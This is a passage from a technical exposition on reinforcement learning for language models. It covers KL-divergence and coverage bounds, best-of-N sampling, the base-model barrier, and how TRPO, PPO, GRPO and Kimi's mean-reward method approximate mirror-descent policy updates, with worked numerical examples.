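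If μ is the conditioned policy, the second part is zero and the divergence is log(1/p), or 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when p = 1/1,000. This is the smallest divergence from π₀ of any policy that always succeeds. Over a response of 5,000 tokens, it averages about 0.0014 nats per token, so the conditioned policy's next-token probabilities are almost always close to the base policy's.

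Setlur and colleagues mean this μ when they say that solutions found in at most R attempts per problem give a divergence of order log R. Finding a solution within R attempts doesn't prove that p is at least 1/R, because an early success can be luck. But the probability of succeeding within R attempts is at most Rp, so p is unlikely to be far below 1/R.

The formal assumption describes a different μ, which always reproduces the one stored solution, so the divergence is the negative log-likelihood of that exact text under the base policy. If the solution has 5,000 tokens that contribute 0.2 nats each on average (a typical token probability of about 0.82), the divergence is 1,000 nats. The base policy would write this exact solution about once in 10⁴³⁴ attempts, even though it solves the problem once in 1,000.

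By the formula, 6.9 of the 1,000 nats come from the difficulty of the problem, and the other 993 come from the choice of one correct solution among all those the base policy might write, which differ in wording, notation and order of steps. For solutions sampled from the conditioned policy, the second part is on average that policy's entropy, a standard measure of the variety of its output.

The size of the divergence greatly affects the guarantee. With an exact critic, 5,000-token solutions and the factor of H restored, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes 6.9 million iterations if the divergence is 6.9 and a billion if it is 1,000.

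The larger number probably overstates the difficulty, because PrefixRL does not imitate the stored text. If two wordings of the next step are equally likely to lead to a correct answer, they have the same Q-value, and an exact update raises their probabilities by the same factor. The trained policy can therefore reach a high success rate while almost never writing the stored solution. However, the proof can't simply replace μ with the conditioned policy, because it would then need the critic to be accurate in the states along all of the conditioned policy's solutions. One stored solution provides only the states along its own path.

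The two values would agree if training used many fresh solutions to each problem. When every training example starts from a newly sampled correct response, the states come from the conditioned policy and the smaller divergence applies. A larger fixed collection hardly helps, since storing K similar solutions per problem lowers the divergence by only log K, or 6.9 nats out of 1,000 for a thousand solutions. Adding more problems with one solution each doesn't help either. Setlur and colleagues remark that with unlimited stored samples, their condition becomes one on the cross-entropy between the source of the solutions and π₀, which is the KL divergence plus the source's entropy. Using fresh solutions would also lose much of the method's advantage, because each one takes an average of 1,000 attempts at p = 1/1,000, and training could no longer reuse old ones.

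Solutions from another model usually increase the second part of the formula, because they reflect that model's phrasing and layout. If their tokens average 0.3 nats instead of 0.2, the divergence of a 5,000-token solution rises from 1,000 to 1,500 nats. A single token that the base policy gives a one-in-a-million probability adds 13.8 nats, twice the contribution of the 1-in-1,000 success rate. Setlur and colleagues trained a Llama model on openings of solutions from a Qwen model, which they describe as more off-policy than Llama's own, and found them about as effective as Llama's. This suggests that unfamiliar wording matters less in practice than the bound implies.

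### The cost of finding a solution

Even the smaller divergence can make learning look easier than it is. For the conditioned policy, exp(KL(μ‖π₀)) = 1/p, the average number of attempts the base policy needs to succeed once. The table uses the printed bound for a gap of 0.1, with an exact critic and whole responses as actions.

| Base success rate | KL(μ‖π₀) | Guaranteed iterations | Average attempts to find a solution |
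|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 460 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,380 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 2,760 | 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 4,140 | 1 billion |

From the first row to the last, the number of iterations rises ninefold and the number of attempts rises 100-million-fold. Only the number of iterations grows logarithmically, and this result requires the algorithm to have the values of actions it may never have sampled.

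Stored solutions have to be found before training, and finding them can take more responses than the training itself. If each response has a probability p = 1/1,000 of being correct, finding one solution to each of 1,000 problems takes about a million responses, more than twice the 410,000 in Setlur and colleagues' main training runs.

exp(KL) gives the cost of the search only if μ is the conditioned policy. For one fixed 5,000-token solution, e¹⁰⁰⁰ is the expected wait for that exact text, which nobody needs. Averaging over problems of unequal difficulty is a further complication, because the average of log(1/p) can be small even if a few problems are almost impossible.

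### Response coverage and best-of-N sampling

Huang and colleagues measure the base policy by its *response coverage*,

C = average over prompts of 1/π₀(optimal responses | x)

With rewards of 1 and 0, C is the average of 1/p, which is the average number of attempts per problem until the first success. Smaller values are better. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines a coefficient for each prompt as the average of μ/π₀ over μ's responses, which also equals 1/p if μ is the conditioned policy.

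The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so log C is at least the conditioned policy's KL(μ‖π₀). The two are equal only if all the problems are equally hard for the base policy. For exact mirror descent on whole responses, Huang and colleagues bound the gap after t steps by log C/(ηt). The same bound holds with the smaller KL(μ‖π₀) in place of log C. In their guarantee for a simplified version of PPO, however, the number of samples grows in proportion to C itself.

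C also bounds the number of responses needed for *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N responses from the base policy, scores them and returns the best, without any training. On a problem with success rate p, all N responses fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most 1/(pN). Averaged over prompts, the failure rate is at most C/N, so about C/ε responses per prompt are enough for a failure rate of ε. For the 1-in-1,000 problem and ε = 0.1, this bound gives 10,000 responses, while the exact calculation gives about 2,300. Best-of-N requires this sampling and a checker for every new question, whereas a trained policy requires the extra computation only during training and can then answer with one response.

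A single problem that the base policy almost never solves can dominate C. Suppose the policy solves 999 problems half the time and one problem once in a billion attempts. The divergence is 0.71, which would suggest about two attempts per problem, but C is about a million. For a failure rate of 0.1, the C/ε formula gives ten million responses per prompt. Four are enough, because failing on the one hard problem adds only 0.001 to the failure rate.

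Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, avoid this by using a *coverage profile*, the probability under μ that the density ratio μ/π₀ is at least N. The KL divergence is the mean log of this ratio, while the coverage profile describes the ratio's tail. They prove that, in the worst case, the gap of best-of-N with on the order of N samples matches the coverage profile up to constants.

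If only the KL divergence is known, the best general guarantee for best-of-N requires about exp(KL/ε) responses. With KL = 6.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 10³⁰. The guarantee needs this many because very different sets of problems can have the same divergence. The base policy might solve every problem once in 1,000 attempts, or it might always solve nine problems in ten and solve the tenth once in 10³⁰ attempts. Both sets have a divergence of 6.9. On the first, 2,300 responses per problem give a 90% success rate, but on the second, any improvement beyond the initial 90% takes an impractical number of responses.

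This also helps explain why the bound for exact mirror descent is 70 steps when the uniform set needs only ten. The bound must also hold for the uneven set, where the hardest problems take about 69 steps to reach a success rate of one half with η = 1.

Chen and colleagues tested the distinction on a graph-reasoning task, measuring how far trained models were from the distribution that produced their training data. The KL divergence kept falling during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, the coverage profile predicted best-of-N performance better than the KL divergence did. The final KL divergence also grew in proportion to sequence length, but the coverage profile did not. Length also inflates the divergence for a fixed stored solution.

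In an extreme example, a model learns the probability of a rare event from data in which the event never occurs, so it assigns the event probability zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the model is wrong only when the event happens. PrefixRL's guarantee has a similar weakness. One stored solution that the base policy cannot produce makes KL(μ‖π₀) infinite, even if the other 999 are easy to reach. Dropping that problem makes the bound finite again and lowers the success rate on the full set by at most 0.1 percentage points.

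All of this assumes a reliable checker. With a learned reward model, more samples can make best-of-N worse, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a bad response with a very high score. Huang, Block and colleagues observed this on grade-school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose and then fell as N increased. They prove that if the reward model has a mean squared error of e² on the base policy's responses, no method of choosing a response can guarantee a gap below ¼√(C e²) in the worst case, for coefficients C of at least 16. With C = 1,000 and e = 0.01, this limit is about 0.08, whatever the number of samples.

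### Guarantees that depend on the success rate

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes A*-PO, an algorithm whose guarantee assumes a minimum success rate. A*-PO maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy π₀. One exact whole-response mirror-descent step from the base policy with η = 1/β gives the optimal policy for this objective, π*. A*-PO first draws N responses to each prompt from the base policy to estimate the optimal value of the objective, β log(average of exp(r/β)). It then trains on one new response per prompt at a time, using a least-squares loss to fit β log(π/π₀) to the reward minus the estimated value.

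Brantley and colleagues assume that the base policy solves every training problem with probability at least v > 0, that the policy class contains π*, and that the log-ratios in the loss are bounded. Under these assumptions, the gap between π* and the average trained policy shrinks polynomially with N and the number of iterations. Training needs no deliberate exploration because ordinary sampling finds a success in about 1/v attempts.

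The part of the bound that depends on N is proportional to

√(min(exp(1/β) − 1, 1/v)) / N^(1/4)

apart from the complexity of the policy class and logarithms. For a small β, the required N therefore grows like 1/v². Lowering v from 1/20 to 1/1,000 multiplies it by 2,500, although log(1/v) only rises from 3.0 to 6.9. The guarantee is polynomial in 1/v but exponential in the KL divergence.

A larger β limits the first factor but also weakens the target policy π*. With β = 0.1, π* solves the 1-in-1,000 problem 95.7% of the time, but with β = 1/2 it does so 0.7% of the time.

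Brantley and colleagues illustrate their assumption with v = 0.05, for which 50 attempts include at least one success more than 90% of the time. They don't expect reinforcement learning to solve problems on which all 50 attempts fail. In one experiment, they removed every problem that the base model failed on all eight attempts. This cut training time by 28% and slightly raised accuracy on a test set of competition problems. Setlur and colleagues train on the kind of problem that this filter removes, since their Llama model had failed 512 times on each one.

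Better exploration can reduce the number of responses to check, but not necessarily the number to generate. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts the two numbers separately. In its model, the policy is the base policy reweighted by a linear function of d features of each response, with the same KL penalty. The paper measures coverage by the largest ratio π*/π₀ over all prompts and responses, which is stricter than the average C.

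Earlier work showed that the number of reward checks needed is only polynomial in d, even if this ratio is very large. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm may still need to generate a number of responses at least on the order of the ratio, if the features have enough dimensions and the algorithm checks only a small share of all possible responses. In their construction, one hidden response earns a high reward. An algorithm can either sample from the base policy until that response appears or search the parameter space, which takes exponentially many samples in d. The penalty caps the ratio at exp(1/β) for rewards of at most 1, so the lower bound can't exceed that order.

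The SpannerSampling algorithm generates many responses from the base policy but checks a pair of responses only if the difference between their features differs enough from those already checked. The number of checks is polynomial in the feature dimension d and does not grow with the coverage ratio, while the number of generated responses grows in proportion to the ratio. This saves a lot of work if a person has to judge each response. For mathematics problems with known answers, a check takes almost no compute compared with generating thousands of tokens, so the saving is small, and the compute needed for generation still grows with the coverage ratio.

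Foster and colleagues also show that the largest ratio for a single token can replace the ratio for whole responses if the algorithm can restart from partial responses and the optimal values are linear in known features. On the hidden string with a uniform base policy, this would replace 2ᴴ with 2. But the features would have to reveal the string, because any method needs roughly 2ᴴ attempts without further information.

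### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study how far reinforcement learning can improve on the base model. In their setup, each prompt has exactly one correct response of H tokens, from a vocabulary of size k. The next-token probabilities are a softmax of linear scores, and some set of weights gives every correct token a score at least γ higher than any alternative. Because only one response is correct, the conditioned policy and the policy that copies the stored solution are the same, and KL(μ‖π₀) is log(1/α) for both, where α is the base model's probability of the correct response. This setting is harsher than ordinary text, where a model may succeed often even if it gives any particular solution a tiny probability.

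Their algorithm checks a response from the current policy first. If it is wrong, the algorithm draws further responses, half from the base model and half uniformly at random, until one is correct or a limit is reached. It then trains on the correct response. If the base model gives the correct responses a probability of at least α, the number of reward checks for an error of ε is of order

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

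up to logarithms. The two terms add because the learner makes only about 1/γ² mistakes that require a search, and each search takes about 1/α checks. On other prompts one check is enough. An algorithm that may check only one response per prompt needs about 1/(αεγ²). With α = 1/1,000, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the formulas give about 100,000 and a million.

If α varies between prompts, the number of samples needed depends on the *likelihood quantile*. At level ε, this is essentially the value of α that a fraction 1 − ε of the prompts exceed. Prompts with very small α matter only if they make up more than a fraction ε of the set, where ε is the error one is willing to accept. In the earlier set of 1,000 problems, the single 1-in-a-billion problem has no effect at ε = 0.1.

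The barrier appears when the target error is smaller than the share of prompts on which the base model does no better than random guessing. Suppose that share is 5%, and the base model gives the correct response a probability of 1/1,000 on the other 95%. Reaching an error of 6% then takes a number of checks proportional to 1,000, while reaching 4% takes a number proportional to kᴴ in the worst case. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that every algorithm that uses only the base model and rewards for complete responses faces this barrier on at least one problem of the kind they study.

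Better pretraining doesn't remove the barrier in this setting. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, any pretraining method can produce a model that does no better than random guessing on a share ε of prompts. With many more examples, ordinary supervised training already reaches an error of about ε, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to improve.

In a comparison of the Qwen3-8B base model with its post-trained version on 500 competition problems, the post-trained model had higher likelihood quantiles over most of the range, but both models' quantiles were estimated at zero on the hardest problems. This is consistent with a barrier but is weak evidence for one, because an estimate from limited samples can't distinguish a problem the model can't solve from one it solves very rarely.

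For a response of H tokens from a vocabulary of size k, a reward after each token reduces the worst case from about kᴴ checks per search to about Hk, because the learner can search one position at a time. With 30 binary symbols, that means about 60 checks instead of a billion. The base model also meets a much weaker requirement, since it only has to give enough probability to each correct next token, rather than to the whole response. If that probability is at least 0.01, a search over 1,000 tokens takes about 100,000 checks, up to logarithmic factors, even though the probability of the whole response could be as low as 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

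A checker for partial responses must determine whether each one matches the one correct solution, which is much harder than comparing a final answer. A stored solution provides similar information without a separate checker. The lower bound assumes that the base model and the rewards are the only sources of information, so it does not apply if a person or a stronger model wrote the stored solutions.

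## How PPO, GRPO and Kimi's method approximate the update

TRPO approximates the natural policy gradient quite closely. Many papers, including Setlur and colleagues', also describe its descendants PPO and GRPO as approximations, but they are only loose ones because neither uses the Fisher information matrix. The squared-loss method that Moonshot AI used for its Kimi models can come closer, depending on how thoroughly training minimises the loss.

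### TRPO limits the KL divergence of each step

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, introduced TRPO for robot control and video games. The current policy πₜ generates a batch of samples. For any candidate policy π, the *importance ratio* of a sampled action is

u = π(a | s) / πₜ(a | s)

and the *surrogate objective* is the average of u × A over the batch, where A is the action's estimated advantage. The surrogate estimates how much π would gain over πₜ if both visited the same states. This is nearly true for a small change, so TRPO maximises the surrogate subject to a limit δ on the average of KL(πₜ‖π) over the sampled states.

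If the surrogate is approximated linearly and the KL divergence quadratically, the solution points along F⁻¹∇J, the direction of the natural policy gradient. TRPO finds this direction with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of F with vectors, so it never stores F itself. Both approximations can be inaccurate for a large step, so TRPO checks the step before accepting it. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes, it shrinks the step until the surrogate exceeds its old value and the measured KL divergence is within the limit. If no step passes both tests, it keeps the old policy.

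TRPO puts πₜ first in the divergence, while the mirror-descent step puts it second. For small steps, the two divergences agree to second order. More importantly, TRPO fixes the size of the change in the policy, while the natural policy gradient fixes the step size η. With η = 1, the natural gradient raises a success rate from 50% to 73%, or from 0.1% to 0.27%. With δ = 0.01 and a single problem, TRPO can raise 50% only to about 57%, but it can raise 0.1% to about 1.35%.

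In their robot experiments, Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO, with δ set to 0.01, to the natural policy gradient. For the natural policy gradient, they tried step sizes a factor of three apart and kept the best. Both methods did well on the two easier tasks, but only TRPO learned to make a simulated hopper and walker move forward.

The theory behind TRPO uses a KL penalty instead of a limit and guarantees that no step makes the policy worse. When advantages are at most 1, the penalty's coefficient is 4γ/(1 − γ)², which is about 40,000 for γ = 0.99, so the steps would be tiny. The practical algorithm gives up this guarantee. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar bound for text without discounting. It subtracts 2H(H − 1)D² from the estimated gain, where H is the number of tokens and D is the largest total variation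 distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability) in any state. With 1,000 tokens and D = 0.001, the subtraction is about 2, which is more than any policy could gain if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The main obstacle to using TRPO for language models is the amount of computation it requires. Schulman and colleagues found that the extra work took only slightly more computation than the gradient, but their network for video games had 33,500 parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters is about 240,000 times larger, and each update still needs repeated Fisher products and extra evaluations of the policy.

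### PPO replaces the limit with clipping

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted TRPO's stability from ordinary gradient steps. PPO samples a batch with πₜ and takes several gradient steps on it. For each sampled action, it maximises

min(u × A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest endpoint. A typical ε is 0.2.

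Suppose a token has probability 0.10 under πₜ and an advantage of +0.5. The objective rises with u until u = 1.2, where the token's probability is 0.12. Above that, the objective stays at 0.6, so the gradient from this token is zero. If the advantage is −0.5, the gradient lowers the token's probability until it reaches 0.08, where u = 0.8, and is zero below that.

| Importance ratio u | Gradient if A = +0.5 | Gradient if A = −0.5 |
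|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | raises the probability | zero |
| 1.0 | raises the probability | lowers the probability |
| 1.3 | zero | lowers the probability |

Two of the corner entries are nonzero because the formula takes a minimum. If updates for other tokens push a good token's ratio down to 0.7, the gradient still raises it. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping without the minimum and found that it performed extremely badly.

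At the first gradient step on a batch, π equals πₜ and every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the gradient is the plain policy gradient, as in REINFORCE with a baseline. If an implementation takes only one gradient step per batch, PPO differs from REINFORCE only in how it estimates advantages. Schulman and colleagues used the optimiser Adam for PPO, which rescales the step for each parameter separately. This partly protects against badly scaled parameters, but it ignores the interactions between parameters that are represented in the Fisher matrix.

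Later gradient steps on the same batch bring PPO closer to the idea behind TRPO because they keep improving the surrogate near πₜ. Clipping affects how far these steps move the policy. It cuts off a token's gradient at the same ratio whether its advantage is 0.01 or 0.9, whereas the mirror-descent step multiplies a probability by exp(ηA), so a larger advantage leads to a larger change.

Schulman and colleagues also tested a version with a KL penalty towards πₜ, which is closer to mirror descent. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best fixed KL penalty averaged 0.72, and the best penalty adjusted during training averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39. The experiments used small networks and three runs per task, so the gap between clipping and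 the penalties may not carry over to language models. But the results don't support the view that PPO works well because it is close to the natural policy gradient.

### Why clipping is not a KL limit

Once a token's ratio is clipped, that token contributes no gradient, but gradients from other samples can still push its ratio further outside the range because all tokens share the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues found maximum ratios above 4 on almost all of their control tasks, although the upper end of the range was 1.2. In a sample of a million actions, they found that the condition under which the next gradient step pushes a clipped ratio further out held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

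Clipping also depends only on the actions in the batch. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first. If the probabilities change to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the sampled token's ratio is exactly 1, but KL(πₜ‖π) is infinite. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are at least three actions. Mirror descent uses the reverse divergence, KL(π‖πₜ), which is only 0.26 here, so the example is stronger evidence against treating PPO as a version of TRPO than against treating it as a version of mirror descent.

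If the ratios of all actions stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation distance could not exceed 0.1. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) derives a similar condition, but PPO does not enforce it.

Large vocabularies bring a further problem, because the ratio depends strongly on how likely a token was to begin with. Qi and colleagues compare two changes:

| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | Outside 0.8 to 1.2? | Probability moved | KL(π‖πₜ) |
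|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | yes | 0.0099 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | no | 0.19 | 0.43 |

The divergences in the last column assume that all other tokens keep their relative probabilities. Clipping permits a change whose divergence is about twelve times larger than that of the change it blocks. A token with a probability above 0.83 cannot reach a ratio of 1.2, so clipping does not limit its increase.

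PPO clips each token's probability ratio separately, but a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.2, the response becomes 83 million times as likely, even though every token is within the clipping range.

### GRPO compares responses within a group

PPO usually trains a second network to estimate the value of each state. GRPO, which the laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2024, avoids this cost by sampling a group of G responses to each prompt. The advantage of response i is

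Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in the response gets this same advantage. Most of the rest comes from PPO, including the importance ratio for each token and the clipping. Qi and colleagues therefore count GRPO as a variant of PPO.

GRPO can give every token in a response the same advantage because the response's final reward is an unbiased, though very noisy, estimate of each token's Q-value. The critic's training examples use the final reward in the same way. The mean reward for the prompt may differ from the value of a later state, but that difference is the same for every possible next token in that state, so it cancels. GRPO estimates each Q-value from a single completion, whereas the natural policy gradient with a critic uses a fitted average over many.

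The original formula also divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token in a correct 100-token answer gets ten times the weight of each token in a correct 1,000-token answer. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the divisions by length and by the standard deviation.

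GRPO has a KL penalty too, but it ties the model to a separate reference policy instead of the current policy πₜ. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate of this penalty for one token:

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

The estimate is never negative. If π generates the token, π_ref/π averages 1, so the first and last terms cancel on average, leaving KL(π‖π_ref).

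### What the two normalisations do to the ideal step

Subtracting the mean reward does not change the exact mirror-descent step, because it multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, and normalisation cancels that factor.

Dividing by the standard deviation does change the step, because it replaces η by η divided by the deviation. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the rewards have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The difference between the advantages of a correct and an incorrect response, which is 1 without the division, becomes

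1/√(p(1 − p))

This is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 32 at both p = 0.001 and p = 0.999, so GRPO puts extra weight on nearly impossible and nearly solved problems.

There is a sense in which the division brings GRPO closer to TRPO. A mirror-descent step that raises the log-odds of success by η/√(p(1 − p)) has a KL divergence of about η²/2 whatever the value of p, provided the change is small. Each prompt then gets about the same amount of change, measured by divergence. (TRPO itself limits only the average over all states.)

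But GRPO takes gradient steps instead of mirror-descent steps. In the problem whose only parameter is the log-odds of success, the plain gradient is p(1 − p). GRPO divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards to get √(p(1 − p)), which lies between the plain gradient and the natural gradient's constant step. The table assumes exact averages, η = 1, one gradient step per batch and an initial success rate of 1 in 1,000.

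| Method | First change in the log-odds | Steps to a success rate of one half |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 0.001 | about 1,000 |
| GRPO | 0.032 | about 65 |
| Natural policy gradient | 1 | 7 |

So on this problem GRPO recovers part of the natural gradient's advantage just by changing the weight of each prompt. The weights also change what training maximises. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Davis and Recht that GRPO maximises an arcsine transformation of the success rate. Under this objective, a small improvement at p = 0.001 counts about 16 times as much as an equal improvement at p = 0.5. If the model can solve every problem, the same policies maximise this objective and the success rate itself. The best policies may differ if improvement on one problem makes another worse.

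Real groups provide much less of this benefit. At p = 0.001, a group of 16 contains a correct response only 1.6% of the time, and in every other group all advantages are zero. When a group has one correct response, its own standard deviation is 0.24, so the advantages of correct and incorrect responses differ by 4.1 instead of 32. Averaged over all groups, the first change in the log-odds is about 0.004, which is four times the change from the plain gradient instead of 32 times.

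GRPO computes the standard deviation of a group's rewards from the same samples as the gradient, and Ichihara and colleagues note that the correlation between them may introduce a small bias. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a trade-off in not dividing by the standard deviation. Problems whose rewards vary little no longer get extra weight, but problems with only a few correct answers, which may be the most valuable to learn from, also get less weight.

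### GRPO's gradient as an average over pairs

Zhou and colleagues analyse how the group size affects the noise in GRPO's gradient. Their main results cover a simplified version without the division by the standard deviation, the importance ratio or the KL penalty, and an appendix extends parts of the analysis to all three. They show that the gradient for one prompt is the average, over all pairs of responses i and j in the group, of

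½ (∇log π(yᵢ | x) − ∇log π(yⱼ | x)) × (rᵢ − rⱼ)

Statisticians call this kind of average over all pairs a *U-statistic* and have studied its accuracy since the 1940s. A pair contributes only if its two rewards differ. A group of 16 responses has 120 pairs, of which 64 contribute if half the responses are correct and 15 contribute if only one is.

For B prompts with G responses each, the mean squared error of the gradient has three parts:

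c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG²)

The first part comes from the choice of prompts, the second from the random sampling of responses, and the third from using the group's mean in place of the true average reward. If the total number of responses BG is fixed, the second part is constant. Larger groups reduce the third part but leave fewer prompts, which increases the first. The best group size is √(c₃/c₁), which depends on the model and the data but not on BG.

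The third part shrinks fastest as groups grow, so for large G, GRPO's gradient is about as accurate as one that uses the true average reward for each prompt as its baseline. Zhou and colleagues checked this on 500 arithmetic questions with half-billion-parameter models. The two gradients' errors were already close at G = 8 and nearly indistinguishable at 32 and 64. This result justifies replacing PPO's value network with a group mean, but it doesn't show that GRPO matches the natural policy gradient, because the comparison included only plain gradients.

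The evidence for a single best group size is weaker. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Zhou and colleagues fixed the total at 1,024 responses per update and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times for each of six group sizes. A group size of 32 gave the highest accuracy at every checkpoint except the first, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. On harder problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, the best group size was 64 when the total was 1,024 or 2,048 responses, but 128 when it was 4,096, although the theory predicts that the best size does not depend on the total. Each of these settings was run only once, and accuracy at the largest total ranged from 76.7% to 77.6% across group sizes.

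For very hard problems, getting at least one success in the group matters more than the quality of the baseline. At p = 0.001, even a group of 1,000 samples has only a 63% chance of containing at least one success.

### Fitting the log-probability ratio to the reward

Another family of methods starts from the solution of the mirror-descent step. With whole responses as actions, taking logarithms of the exact update gives

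log(πₜ₊₁(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)) = η r(x, y) − log Zₜ(x)

The right side is a target for how much the log-probability of each response should change. One can therefore sample responses from πₜ and train π to minimise the average of

½ (log(π(y | x)/πₜ(y | x)) − η r(x, y) + log Zₜ(x))²

If the network can represent πₜ₊₁ and log Zₜ is known, the exact mirror-descent step has zero loss. Brantley and colleagues' algorithm, A*-PO, minimizes a loss of this kind with the base policy in place of πₜ.

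When the parameter change dθ is small, fully minimising this loss gives a natural policy gradient step without computing F. The log-ratio is then approximately dθ · ∇log π(y | x), so the loss is a least-squares regression of η times the rewards on the scores ∇log π(y | x). Kakade showed in 2001 that the solution to such a regression is the natural gradient step, dθ = ηF⁻¹∇J. The constant log Zₜ does not affect the solution, because the scores average to zero.

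A single gradient step on the squared loss from π = πₜ, where the log-ratio is zero, instead follows the plain policy gradient multiplied by η. PPO's first step on each batch has the same direction, as does GRPO's without its divisions by response length and reward standard deviation. In later steps, the squared loss's gradient for a response shrinks smoothly as the log-ratio approaches its target, and reverses if the log-ratio overshoots. The clipping in PPO and GRPO sets the gradient to zero at a fixed ratio and never reverses it.

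In practice, training takes too few steps to minimise the loss. A batch also contains only thousands of responses for a model with billions of parameters, so many different updates fit the sampled targets equally well. These updates may change the probabilities of unsampled responses in very different ways.

### Two ways to avoid the normalising constant

The exact target contains log Zₜ, which depends on the rewards of all possible responses. REBEL, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes it by comparing two responses y and y′ to the same prompt. Subtracting one target from the other gives

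log(πₜ₊₁(y | x)/πₜ(y | x)) − log(πₜ₊₁(y′ | x)/πₜ(y′ | x)) = η (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

and the loss is the squared difference between the two sides. The exact mirror-descent step still satisfies this equation for every pair. The first gradient step on this loss uses the same products of score differences and reward differences as Zhou and colleagues' formula for GRPO. It also has the same weakness on hard problems. With p = 0.001, the two responses in a pair have different rewards only 0.2% of the time, and a pair with equal rewards says nothing about which answers are correct.

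Kimi K1.5 and K2 use a simpler method, which Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, analyse. It replaces log Zₜ with η times the average reward of the responses to the prompt. The target becomes

η (r(x, y) − average reward)

which is η times the advantage. (Xu and colleagues also mention methods that train a value network to estimate log Zₜ, or that estimate it from the other terms of the loss.)

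The approximation is good when η is small. On the 1-in-1,000 problem with η = 1, log Zₜ is 0.0017 and the mean-reward version is 0.001, and the resulting steps are almost identical. With η = 100, log Zₜ is 93.1 but the mean-reward version is 0.1. Values of η this large are realistic, since Xu and colleagues' experiments include an equivalent setting.

With η = 100, the new targets are impossible to reach. Reaching them would require multiplying the probability of each correct response by e^99.9, but the total probability of the correct responses starts at 0.001 and cannot exceed 1. Even with unlimited samples, the policy that minimises the loss raises the success rate only from 0.1% to about 29%, while the exact mirror-descent step with the same η raises it to almost exactly 100%. When the initial success rate is 50%, both steps raise it to almost 100%.

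### The extra penalty from the mean-reward baseline

Xu and colleagues show that this compromise is itself an exact mirror-descent step with a second penalty. The policy that minimises the loss also maximises

average reward − (1/η) KL(π‖πₜ) − c χ²(π‖πₜ)

where χ²(π‖πₜ) is the average of (π/πₜ − 1)² over responses from πₜ. The chi-squared divergence grows with the square of the probability ratio, so it penalises large increases far more than the KL divergence does. The coefficient c is not a setting that anyone chooses. It follows from η and the distribution of rewards, and with rewards of 1 and 0 it approaches p(1 − p)/2 as η grows.

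The second penalty therefore remains when η is so large that the KL penalty has almost vanished. Suppose a step raises the success rate from p to p′ without changing the relative probabilities among correct responses or among incorrect ones. The chi-squared divergence is then (p′ − p)²/(p(1 − p)), so for very large η the penalty approaches (p′ − p)²/2. Near p′ = 1, this penalty grows by about 1 − p for each unit of reward added, which leaves a net gain of about p. That is half the added reward if p is 0.5, but only a thousandth if p is 0.001, which explains why the method makes cautious updates on problems the model rarely solves.

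With exact rewards, this caution only slows learning. When the targets come from a small group, it is useful because it limits how much one lucky sample affects the incorrect responses. For example, with 16 responses, η = 100 and log Zₜ estimated from the group itself, every target is 0 if all 16 responses fail. If one succeeds, the target for each incorrect response drops to −97, which corresponds to making it e^97 times less likely. With the mean-reward baseline, the target drops only to about −6.

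Xu and colleagues trained models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each batch contained 512 problems with 16 responses to each, and they took 16 gradient steps per batch. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaging over 32 attempts per problem. The table shows the average score for the two years, in per cent, and the mean-reward method's score is for its best setting of η. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips one ratio for the whole response instead of one for each token.

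| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| Plain policy gradient, new samples at every step | 18.5 | – |
| Mean-reward baseline | 19.6 | 44.0 |

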